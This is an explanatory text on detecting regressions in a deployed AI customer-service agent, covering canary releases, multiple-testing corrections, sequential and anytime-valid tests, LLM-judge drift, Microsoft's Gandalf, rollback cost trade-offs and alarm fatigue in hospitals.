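A 5% canary release of the billing agent includes only 40 Spanish conversations a day. On average, a sound version makes a serious error in 0.8 of them, and the faulty version in 4.8. If the firm checks all 40 and flags the version when three or more contain a serious error, it catches the fault on 87% of days and wrongly flags a sound version on just under 5% of days.

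A 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable when a firm tests one group of customers. If the firm tests 25 groups separately at that rate, and the groups are independent, the chance that a sound version sets off at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 25 groups and an overall limit of 5%, each group's test is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5% even when the groups overlap, but each test needs stronger evidence to trigger a rollback.

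| Test of the Spanish group | Errors needed | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One group, one day | 3 in 40 | 87% |
| 25 groups, one day | 5 in 40 | 53% |
| 25 groups, three days | 9 in 120 | 96% |

Over three days of canary traffic, the fault causes only about 12 extra errors among Spanish-speaking customers, so waiting is reasonable here. But this fault is very large. The three-day test would catch a fault that doubled these customers' error rate to 4% only about one time in 20.

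The Holm correction, which Ray and colleagues applied to their five language comparisons, is somewhat less strict than the Bonferroni correction but gives the same overall guarantee. It tests the strongest result against the Bonferroni limit, the next strongest against the limit for one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails.

The firm can also change which conversations it checks. A random audit of 200 conversations a day at full traffic includes about eight in Spanish. If the firm instead audits 100 Spanish conversations and 100 others, it learns far more about the Spanish ones and can still estimate the overall rate by weighting the two results 4% and 96%.

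Another option is to pool related groups. The simplest way is to test them as one group, such as all customers whose replies pass through the same translated prompt. A more moderate method keeps the groups separate but moves each one's estimated error rate towards the rate in related groups. Suppose the firm gives the other languages' 2% error rate the weight of 100 conversations, which adds 2 errors in 100 conversations to each group's data. Five errors in 40 Spanish conversations then give an estimate of (5 + 2) ÷ 140 = 5%, compared with a raw rate of 12.5%. After 24 errors in 200, the estimate is 26 ÷ 300, or 8.7%, which is closer to the raw rate of 12% because the group's own data now count for more.

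Pooling groups helps only if they are likely to share a fault. Merging all five languages other than English in *τ-Multilingual* would have made Korean look much better than it was. Even Korean and Mandarin had different problems, since the agents failed to respond more often in Korean and interrupted more often in Mandarin.

### Pooled and grouped monitoring compared

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured what a pooled monitor misses. A cheap model scored a stream of 1,200 AI-written responses across six topics on five qualities, such as helpfulness, and a stronger judge scored a sample of them. From the 300th response onwards, Li made one topic worse by drawing its responses from those that the stronger judge had rated poorly and the cheap model had rated well. The responses and scores were real, but Li arranged the decline. The table gives the share of 60 runs in which each monitor missed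 a mild decline.

| Responses the stronger judge scored | Pooled across topics | Separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 27–28% |

The grouped monitor did better even with a Bonferroni correction for 30 combinations of topic and quality, but separating the topics barely helped at the smallest sample size. When the decline was severe, the pooled monitor caught it in some runs. With the stronger judge scoring 30% of responses, the pooled monitor missed a severe decline in 58% of runs, compared with 5% for the grouped monitor.

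The monitor's tolerance may explain much of this. Li's grouped monitor ignores drops of less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pooled monitor has the same tolerance, the score for a topic with a sixth of the traffic would have to fall by 0.30 before the average fell by 0.05, and more sampling would not change that. The Spanish group in the billing example is a quarter of that size, so pooling would hide even larger drops, and a grouped monitor would need more traffic to detect them.

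A grouped monitor also depends on a judge that is equally good for every group. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the LLM judge ranked the accents much as people did but understated the differences. Li checks the judge against a fixed set of responses that people have labelled, and keeps that set pooled because splitting it by topic would leave too few labels in each. This makes the check weaker when the judge changes for only one topic. If a billing firm's judge became stricter only in Spanish, the change could look just like a fault in the agent, so the firm should keep some labelled Spanish conversations before it lets that judge trigger a rollback.

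### Rolling back for one group

Once the firm has found the Spanish fault, it can return only the affected customers to the old version. If the new version lowers everyone else's error rate from 2% to 1.5%, they keep that improvement.

| Serious errors a day | Spanish | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version for everyone | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| New version for everyone | 96 | 288 | 384 |
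| Old version for Spanish only | 16 | 288 | 304 |

The new version lowers total errors even though Spanish-speaking customers experience six times as many, so a firm that looked only at the average would keep it. A full rollback would protect those customers but cause 96 extra errors a day for everyone else. Rolling back only for Spanish-speaking customers avoids both problems.

A partial rollback works only if the firm can identify the group before the agent acts. An account's language setting may be out of date, and a customer may open with an account number and then continue in Spanish. Switching versions mid-conversation can lose what the first version had looked up, so the firm may prefer to choose the version from the customer's first full sentence and accept some mistakes. If the group shares a dialect or disability that the firm does not record, a partial rollback would require classifying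 people by how they speak or type. Few customers would welcome that, and a full rollback is usually better.

Whether this split is fair is harder to settle. The Spanish-speaking customers are no worse off than before the release, but they miss every later improvement while they stay on the old version. The team has little reason to hurry because the overall figures look healthy. A firm that splits its customers this way should set a date by which it will either fix the new version for the excluded group or explain why it cannot.

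Pausing an agent for one group is harder to defend than rolling it back, because that group loses a service that others keep. According to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*, the licensing department removed the foreign-language options altogether. If the billing firm paused its agent in Spanish, it would need staff who could handle 800 Spanish conversations a day, or those customers would wait longer than everyone else.

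Dividing the work by task avoids some of these problems. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, has started using its AI voice agent for a small share of calls about routine broadband faults (TeleSemana, *Virgin Media O2 crea un equipo de 150 agentes para atender llamadas*, 2026). A separate team of 150 people handles long-running problems and helps vulnerable customers. The company had found that these two groups and nuisance callers were a small set of callers but made about half of its repeat contacts. If the voice agent made errors, the company could withdraw it from one kind of call without sorting customers by language or accent. It would still need a record of which customers are vulnerable, and some of them will never have told the company.

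## How an automatic threshold decides

Once a firm has chosen a signal and the groups of customers to watch, it must decide how large a change should trigger a rollback and how much evidence to require. For the billing agent, a simple hard threshold would be "roll back if the serious-error rate exceeds 5% in any five minutes". This limit looks safe because the normal rate is 2%. This example assumes for now that a judge labels every conversation correctly and immediately.

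The canary release handles 1,000 conversations a day, so a five-minute window contains about 3.5 of them. One error in 3.5 conversations is a 29% error rate, so any window with an error triggers the rule. A sound version makes about 20 serious errors a day, spread over 288 windows. The chance that a window contains at least one is 1 − e^(−20/288), or 6.7%, so the rule fires about 19 times a day even when the version is sound. It fires about 37 times a day with the faulty version.

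More traffic reduces false alarms surprisingly little. At full traffic, a window holds about 69 conversations, so four errors push the error rate above 5%. Chance alone produces four or more errors in about 5% of windows, which still causes about 14 false alarms a day.

### A minimum sample

The obvious improvement is to wait for more conversations. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the rate the firm wants to catch, the number it needs is roughly:

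n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The values of a and b depend on how often the firm will accept a false alarm or a missed fault. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, a is 1.64, and for a 90% chance of catching the fault (the test's power), b is 1.28. With rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 580, or 14 hours of canary traffic. The firm rolls back if 18 or more of the 580 conversations contain a serious error.

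Smaller faults require much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 2,000 conversations, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample required. In an example from its automated feature rollouts, Uber needed about 18,000 users to be 90% confident that a metric averaging 0.8 had not worsened by more than 3%.

### A simultaneous control group

A fixed limit also assumes that the normal rate stays at 2%, so a problem with the billing database could make a sound version fail. The usual statistic for comparing the new version with the old one over the same hours is:

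z = (new rate − old rate) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the error rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. If the versions are equally good, z exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time. After a day with the standard fault, the new version has 40 errors in 1,000 conversations and the old one has 380 in 19,000, so z is 4.3. If the database problem raises both rates to 5%, z stays near zero. The firm can judge a random 1,000 of the old version's conversations instead of all 19,000. If 20 of those had errors, z would still be 2.6.

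*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies both kinds of rule to every code and configuration change at the company. Fixed limits catch gross failures. Comparisons with unchanged machines work better for slow regressions and for measurements that vary with traffic, because daily and weekly patterns affect both changed and unchanged machines. Teams can also switch off a check for the smallest canary groups, which produce too little data to draw a conclusion.

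A comparison can include only conversations whose outcome the firm already knows. The system for managing prediction models in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks incoming data immediately but compares accuracy only up to the latest case with a known outcome. If the billing firm's auditors take two days to check a conversation, the comparison on Wednesday evening covers nothing after Monday evening.

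The same researchers found that a canary release does not always improve results. They tested automatically retrained models on 13 streams of data. When they counted retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. Those models were adapting to changing data, so a delay could leave an outdated model in service. Waiting is less risky for the billing firm because its old version still works as well as before.

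### Cumulative sums for slow drift

Separate batches are a poor way to detect a slow decline. Suppose the new version has gone to all customers, the firm judges 1,000 conversations a day, and the agent's price information gradually goes out of date. Each batch looks only slightly worse than normal, and the count then restarts at zero.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. After each conversation, the firm updates a running total S:

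new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

For each conversation, x is 1 if it contains a serious error and 0 if it does not. The allowance k lies between the normal and faulty error rates. If those are 2% and 4%, the best value of k is about 0.029. At 1,000 conversations a day, a sound version makes 20 errors against an allowance of 29, so the total keeps falling back to zero. A faulty version makes 40, so the total rises by about 11 a day.

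With an alarm limit of 8, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every two months and an average delay of 15 hours for a jump to 4%. A rise to only 3% takes about two days to detect. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms and longer delays. Dubey's anomaly monitor applies the same method within a single run.

### Wald's sequential test

A CUSUM suits a fault that could begin at any time. In a canary release, the firm knows when the new version started and wants a decision on it as soon as the evidence allows. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for quality control in manufacturing, reaches that decision by comparing two explanations after every observation.

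For the billing agent, the explanations are an error rate of 2% and one of 4%. Each conversation adds a score to a running total:

- A serious error adds ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
- A conversation without one adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.

Let α be the accepted chance of a false alarm (5%) and β the accepted chance of missing the fault (10%). The firm rolls back when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), which is 2.89, and approves the version when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), which is −2.25. Between those limits, it keeps judging. In terms of errors, the rule looks like this:

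| Conversations judged | Roll back at | Approve at |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 errors or more | Not yet possible |
| 110 | 8 or more | 0 |
| 200 | 10 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 300 | 13 or more | 5 or fewer |
| 500 | 19 or more | 11 or fewer |

When the fault is real, the average score per conversation is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079. The average number of conversations before a decision is then roughly:

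(0.90 × 2.89 − 0.10 × 2.25) ÷ 0.0079 ≈ 300

That is about half the fixed sample of 580. If the firm judges every conversation in the canary release, the decision takes about seven hours, during which the fault causes about six extra errors. If it judges one in ten, the decision takes three days and the fault causes about 60. Approving a sound version takes slightly longer than rejecting a faulty one, about 310 conversations on average. Some tests run well past 580 conversations, so the firm needs a plan for a canary release that has not reached either limit after a week.

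Wald's test compares only the two error rates the firm chooses. If the true rate is 3%, halfway between them, the test takes about 440 conversations and is about equally likely to favor either one. The firm should therefore set p₁ at the lowest error rate that would make it want to roll back.

An unreliable judge makes the test much slower. Dubey's LLM judge would flag about 62 conversations per 1,000 for the sound version and 72 for the faulty one, so Wald's test needs nearly 3,000 conversations. That takes three days if the judge scores every conversation and a month if it scores one in ten.

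The calculation also treats conversations as independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this poorly describes language models in use, because users react to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, and tools feed results back into later steps. Errors can therefore come in bursts. An hour-long database failure could cause five errors in the first 32 conversations, which is enough for Wald's test to reject the version.

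### Tests that allow constant checking

The fixed-sample tests above keep their 5% false-alarm rate only if the firm looks at the result once, and engineers usually look more often. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix ran the tests in its canary tool, Kayenta, several times during a release to try to catch regressions early. This is called peeking, and each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing many groups of customers does. Even with a fresh batch of 580 conversations for each test, the billing firm would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over the 12 tests that fit in a week-long canary release.

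An anytime-valid test is one the firm can check after every observation without raising its false-alarm rate. One way to build it is as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new version makes more errors than it should. After each conversation, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

1 + λ(x − 0.02)

Again, x is 1 for a serious error and 0 otherwise. The firm must set the size of the bet, λ, before it knows the result. If the version is sound, x averages 0.02 and the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, however long it lasts. The firm therefore rolls back when the money reaches 1/α, which is $20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

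If λ is 1.02, an error doubles the money and a conversation without an error reduces it by about 2%. Wald's test uses the same ratios but takes their logarithms. Sadhuka and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to judge whether a single agent run is failing. Li sets each bet from the results so far, so the firm does not have to guess the size of the fault in advance.

With the fixed bet, the test takes about 400 conversations to catch the standard fault, compared with 300 for Wald's. It also has no threshold for approving a version, so a sound one could stay on trial indefinitely. Lindon and colleagues add a second rule that ends the trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter. The rule also gives developers a maximum sample size, which they need for planning.

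The test compares the whole distribution of a measurement, not just its average. Netflix wanted this for the delay between pressing play and seeing the video, because an update can leave the average unchanged while a few viewers wait much longer. A billing team could use it the same way for response times. It would be too imprecise for the error rate, because even if the team checks the data only once, 1,000 observations estimate a distribution only to within about four percentage points.

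The firm can also combine constant checking with a control group. It pairs each judged conversation from the new version with one from the old, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one contains a serious error. If the versions are equally good, the error is equally likely to come from either one. With the standard fault, it comes from the new version about 67% of the time. A bet on that imbalance takes about 900 pairs to reach $20, which is a little under a day of canary traffic. That is more than twice as long as when the firm knows the normal rate, but a database problem that affects both versions equally will not bias the result.

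### Telling a worse agent from a changed judge

All of these tests assume that the judge keeps the same standard. If the supplier updates the judge's model, or someone edits its scoring instructions, the measured error rate can change even though the agent has not.

Li detects changes in the judge with a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor, and a separate test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Because the anchors stay the same, a worse agent cannot affect that gap, so any shift in it must come from a change in the judge.

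Li used this stream of repeated scores to compare three tests. The first was anytime-valid. The second, a common industry method, was a z-test on a rolling window, rerun after every new score. The third was Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, and Li set its limit using 60 extra streams in which nothing changed. The tests had to detect a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives results for chatbot replies first and summaries second.

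| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | Judge change caught | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |

In 16 of 60 runs on the chatbot replies and 10 of 60 on the summaries, the rolling test raised its alarm before the change had happened, so its apparent speed is misleading. These figures come from a judge's scores on fixed items, and a live agent's error rate could give different ones. The false alarms would still come from repeated testing without correction.

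When the agent's scores fall, Li's system compares two alarms, one from live conversations and one from the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a waiting period of a set number of items after the other alarm, the system attributes the fall to the judge, and otherwise to the agent. The hardest case is a judge that becomes stricter, because its scores make a healthy agent look worse. Li tested this case by giving the judge a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and in every run on summaries. With 50 items, it was right in 91 of 120 runs on the replies.

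These results depend on having enough anchors. Li's main set-up used 200 and scored one for every five items in the stream. In a test with 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the agent. A firm with this smaller set-up could confidently roll back a sound version.

Suppose the billing firm's judge scores 100 live conversations a day, plus one anchor for every five of them, or 20 anchors a day. Li's system needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the more lenient judge, so the firm would need about five days. During a canary release, the control group gives some protection because a stricter judge lowers the scores of both versions. The anchors matter more once one version receives all the traffic and there is no control group for comparison.

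If the agent and the judge both change, the verdict from Li's system identifies only the judge, so the firm should correct the judge and then test the agent again. Staff also have to rescore the anchors whenever the standard changes, for example after a new refund policy.

### Gandalf at Microsoft

*FIRE* (2026) names four published systems that compare a new release with a baseline and control whether it rolls out further: Google's Canary Analysis Service, Netflix's Kayenta, Meta's Conveyor and Microsoft's Gandalf. Gandalf has the best-documented history of stopping releases automatically. In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe more than 18 months of its use in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where over 300 updates could be under way on a single day.

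Gandalf takes in performance measurements such as memory use, failure signals such as crashes and failed requests, and a record of which update reached which machine and when. A fast analysis runs every five minutes and covers the hour before and after each update. A slower analysis runs hourly and covers 30 days, to catch faults that take time to appear. In one case, machines began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software.

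With so many updates in progress, the main difficulty is working out which one caused a fault. Gandalf does this in steps:

1. It forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the past 30 days and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. Each fault counts as a vote against updates that reached the same machine beforehand, and as a veto in favour of updates that arrived afterwards. Votes within an hour of the update carry the most weight.
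3. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the suspected update in the relevant period. Below 80%, it drops the suspicion.
4. It reduces the blame on older updates, so that a new bug with familiar symptoms does not count against a release from weeks ago.
5. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether enough machines and customers are affected to stop the update.

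Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs customers' machines over eight months in 2018, with a precision of 92.4%. If all 155 were real, that implies about 13 false alarms. Its developers report 100% recall, meaning that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could still have missed smaller failures.

The Gandalf paper reports 99.8% recall across more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud. Gandalf raised 39 incidents in those deployments, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real faults, which is 95% recall by the usual definition. The higher figure seems to count the two misses against all the deployments, most of which had no fault.

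Engineers did not trust Gandalf at first. When it stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources, the team said from experience that the failures were unrelated to the update, and the release manager bypassed the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage for the same reason. This time the team investigated, found a real regression, and had a fix ready by the time customers reported problems. Many teams later required Gandalf's approval before an update could move to the next region.

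Li and colleagues credit this change to the complex failures Gandalf caught and to the evidence it showed with each decision, such as the affected machines and a before-and-after chart. They built the system and chose the cases, so they may have left out teams that stayed sceptical.

### Why wrong answers are harder to measure

A crashed machine leaves a record within minutes, and engineers rarely disagree about whether it crashed, but logs can look normal when a balance is wrong. Even Gandalf depended on clear records. It missed twice, once because logs were incomplete and once because a component reported a generic timeout instead of the specific error.

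Gandalf's attribution step also works best when a fault is new or rare. If a new version of the billing agent sends badly formatted account numbers, nearly all the resulting lookup errors come from that version, and the 80% rule identifies it. The standard fault, however, only makes an existing kind of error more common. The canary release produces 40 of the day's 420 serious errors, less than 10%, so the rule would miss the faulty version, although comparing error rates would catch it.

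Newer systems have improved the rules more than the measurements. At Meta, KL and colleagues let teams replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to see which real faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Replay testing, together with better default checks and other changes, reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. When a check fails, most of Meta's release systems roll back automatically, and some pause and call the on-call engineer.

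Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes how the company automatically rolls back its prediction models when error rates, response times or processor use pass a limit. For agents, Uber says it also needs behavioural signals, such as policy compliance and the rate of invented answers, and it was still extending its safety practices to cover them.

KL and colleagues found that most teams never changed the default checks Meta gave them. These checks cover processor and memory use, crashes and error ratios, so they would miss a wrong balance.

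## False alarms and what an unnecessary rollback costs

When regressions are rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false. Suppose the billing agent has a real regression on 2% of days. The firm's detector fires on 95% of those days, and also on 5% of the days when nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 days, the firm can expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 19 | 1 | 20 |
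| No regression | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alarms are real, or 28%. If b is the share of days with a regression, c the share of those the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is:

bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)

Catching more regressions hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector caught every regression, only 29% of its alarms would be correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share to 66%. Microsoft's Gandalf system kept its false-alarm rate far lower than that. Only about 3% of the regional deployments that Li and colleagues describe had a real fault, yet 95% of Gandalf's alarms were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 58 sound deployments, and 39% of its alarms would have been correct.

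An alarm is also more likely to be real just after a release, because regressions are more likely then. If one release in five introduces a regression, an alarm from the same detector on the first day of a release is real 83% of the time.

### When an alarm justifies a rollback

Let p be the probability of a fault, F the cost of rolling back a sound version, and M the cost of leaving a faulty one running. A rollback wastes (1 − p)F on average, and leaving the version in place costs pM. The rollback is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

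p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose each serious error costs the billing firm $225. At full traffic the standard fault adds 400 serious errors a day, so M is $90,000 for each further day. If a day on the old version costs $10,000 when the new version is sound, rolling back is less expensive on average whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%. At 28%, a rollback costs about $7,200 on average and inaction about $25,000, so the firm can let the detector roll back automatically.

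If M were also $10,000, a rollback would be justified only if the alarm had more than a 50% chance of being real. Rolling back would cost $7,200 on average, while doing nothing would cost $2,800. The alarm should then go to a person, who can look for more evidence. A second detector could supply some of it. If that detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, an alarm from both would be real 88% of the time. Two LLM judges would probably share many mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

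The firm can use this rule without knowing exact costs. If 28% of alarms are real, a rollback is justified whenever M is more than about 2.6 times F.

The rule leaves out a third choice, asking an engineer before doing anything. With M at $90,000 a day, each hour of waiting on an alarm with a 28% chance of being real costs about $1,050 on average. If the engineer always reached the right answer, asking would cost less than an automatic rollback as long as the answer came within about seven hours. An alert sent at 2 a.m. that nobody reads until 10 a.m. has already waited eight.

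Li and colleagues found that Microsoft teams with few engineers preferred a system that sent only true alarms, while teams running critical services insisted on catching every fault. For the update that fixed the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on millions of machines, Microsoft tuned Gandalf to miss as few faults as possible. It accepted more false alarms because it had enough engineers to investigate every one.

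### What makes up the cost

The $10,000 cost of a false rollback at full traffic might break down as follows. The figures are invented and assume that the new version was an improvement.

| Cost | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| More work for staff | The old version passes 400 more conversations to people, at $6 each | $2,400 |
| Lost fixes | A corrected billing mistake returns and causes 20 serious errors, at $225 each | $4,500 |
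| Interrupted tasks | Staff pick up about 140 conversations that were in progress | $800 |
| Investigation | Engineers spend 23 hours looking for a fault, at $100 an hour | $2,300 |

A false pause costs far more than a false rollback because staff would have to take over the 14,000 conversations a day that the agent normally finishes alone. At $6 each, that comes to $84,000 a day, assuming the firm has enough staff. This cost alone raises the threshold for a pause to 48%, so the 28% alarm justifies an automatic rollback but not an automatic pause.

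Interrupted tasks can also cause errors. If the new version has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, the old version may pay it again. To prevent this, the firm can let open conversations finish on the version that started them. If that version is faulty, doing so adds about three serious errors at full traffic.

The bar is higher in a canary release, at 67%. M falls to $4,500 a day because the fault reaches few customers, but F stays at roughly $9,200 because engineers still have to investigate and a false rollback delays the improvements for everyone by a day. An alarm on the first day, at 83%, still clears the bar, but an alarm at 28% does not.

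False alarms can also slow later releases. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft's earlier, noisier checks led to long email exchanges before a release could continue. Microsoft's later system, Gandalf, cut deployment time by more than half, although some of that improvement came from replacing manual approvals.

### Waiting periods

An automatic system can switch between versions repeatedly if it restores the new version whenever that version's error rate is below the limit. After a rollback, the new version has no traffic and therefore no errors, so the system restores it and the fault returns. The system can also switch a sound version on and off repeatedly if its error rate is near the limit. With one switch an hour, the interrupted conversations alone would cost about $19,000 a day, nearly twice as much as a single false rollback.

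A waiting period after each rollback prevents this. The billing firm might keep the old version in place for 24 hours unless a person decides otherwise. It can also use separate limits, so that an error rate of 4% triggers the rollback but the new version returns only after its error rate stays below 2.5% in a fresh canary release. After a second rollback of the same version, only a person should be able to restore it. The pause triggers must stay active throughout, because the old version can also fail.

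Waiting *before* a rollback is riskier. Some monitoring systems can require a measurement to stay above its limit for a set time before they send an alert, and Google advises against this. If the set time is an hour, a total outage triggers no alert for an hour, the same delay as for a slight excess of errors. A brief recovery also restarts the wait, so with a ten-minute requirement, a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger an alert.

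### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

People who receive many false alarms may also start to ignore alarms or answer them slowly. This is called alarm fatigue, and much of the research on it comes from hospitals.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

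A single patient accounted for 45% of the reviewed alarms, so the overall percentage could easily differ in another month. That patient's heartbeat was too faint in most of the monitor's electrical readings. One reading was strong enough, but the monitor's software did not use it properly.

Many real alarms needed no treatment either. The study found 168 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implant ended each episode. The rhythm lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, in only 12 cases, and all 12 were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have removed the other 156 alarms, but it would also have delayed the 12 life-threatening ones. Drew and colleagues considered that delay too long and suggested a ten-second limit.

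*These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a study that used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or one in 235. The median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes.

Slow responses were not necessarily mistakes. The lead author, Christopher Bonafide, told HealthDay that the nurses were "doing a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important", and the delays did not endanger any of the children. But nurses responded more slowly towards the end of the working day.

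Some ignored alarms have been fatal. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration database from January 2005 to June 2010. The Commission's own database has 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, including 80 deaths.

Neither count gives a death rate. Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary and covers a small proportion of events, and industry experts think the regulator's figure is too low. The counts also include deaths with causes other than alarm fatigue. The Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but its reports also cite missing or inadequate alarm systems (30 events) and alarms that staff could not hear in some areas (25).

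### Attempts to reduce hospital alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms, but the evidence that this helps patients is weak. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues tested new default alarm settings combined with standard training in one intensive care unit and found that the combination was not enough to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, 2016).

Other studies found that nurses handled alarms better after training or reminders. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), researchers watched 60 nurses in an Iranian hospital for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a four-hour workshop. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, but the study had no control group, so something else may have caused the rise. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*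 (2026) used a control group, but without random assignment. Nurses who used the reminder adjusted alarm limits more often than the others and responded faster than they had before.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviewed nine studies and linked a range of interventions to fewer alarms and less fatigue, but the studies rarely measured patient outcomes. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026), Ong, Vidanes and colleagues concluded that it was still uncertain whether improvements last. The strength of the link between the number of alarms and fatigue is also unclear. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

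Koomen, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude*, recommend ranking alarms by importance, as airlines do. When one engine fails on a modern airliner with several, a caution appears on a screen but no alarm sounds. Koomen and colleagues warn that simply widening the limits on hospital monitors would probably make the monitors less safe, because they would detect real changes later.

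### Error budgets and burn-rate alerts

Software teams also rank alarms by urgency. A page calls the on-call engineer at any hour, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. Google recommends basing both on how reliable the service is for its customers. An overloaded server would then not trigger a page if it wasn't delaying any customers.

The team sets a target, called a service level objective, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget. A simple rule would send an alert whenever the error rate reached 0.1% over ten minutes. That rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target, because ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the month's budget.

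Google's preferred method uses the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 2 it lasts 15. The share of the budget spent is the burn rate multiplied by the time elapsed, divided by 30 days. Google suggests these starting points:

| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget spent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
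| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Page |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Page |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | Ticket |

Each alert also requires a high burn rate over a shorter period, usually a twelfth as long, so the one-hour alert stops about five minutes after the errors do instead of up to an hour later.

Google reports good experience with this method but gives no before-and-after count of false alarms. SoundCloud, a much smaller company that adopted Google's practices, warns in *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* that copying them blindly "could go horribly wrong". Meta's false-positive rate fell after it introduced replay testing and other changes, which is one of the few measured improvements in this area.

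### Adapting these methods to an agent

Alerts set at Google's suggested burn rates would be slow to catch the billing fault. Suppose the firm allows serious errors in 2.5% of conversations, or 15,000 of the 600,000 it handles in 30 days. At full traffic, the fault raises the error rate to 4%, a burn rate of 1.6. Even the slower of the two paging alerts needs a burn rate of 6, or serious errors in 15% of conversations, so nobody is paged. A ticket opens after about 18 hours, when the three-day average passes 2.5%, and by then the fault has caused 300 extra errors.

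The method suits services that almost never fail, where a bad release can multiply the error rate many times. An agent fails more often, so a serious regression may only double its error rate. In an extreme case Google gives, a service with a 90% target could never trigger the one-hour page, because even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10.

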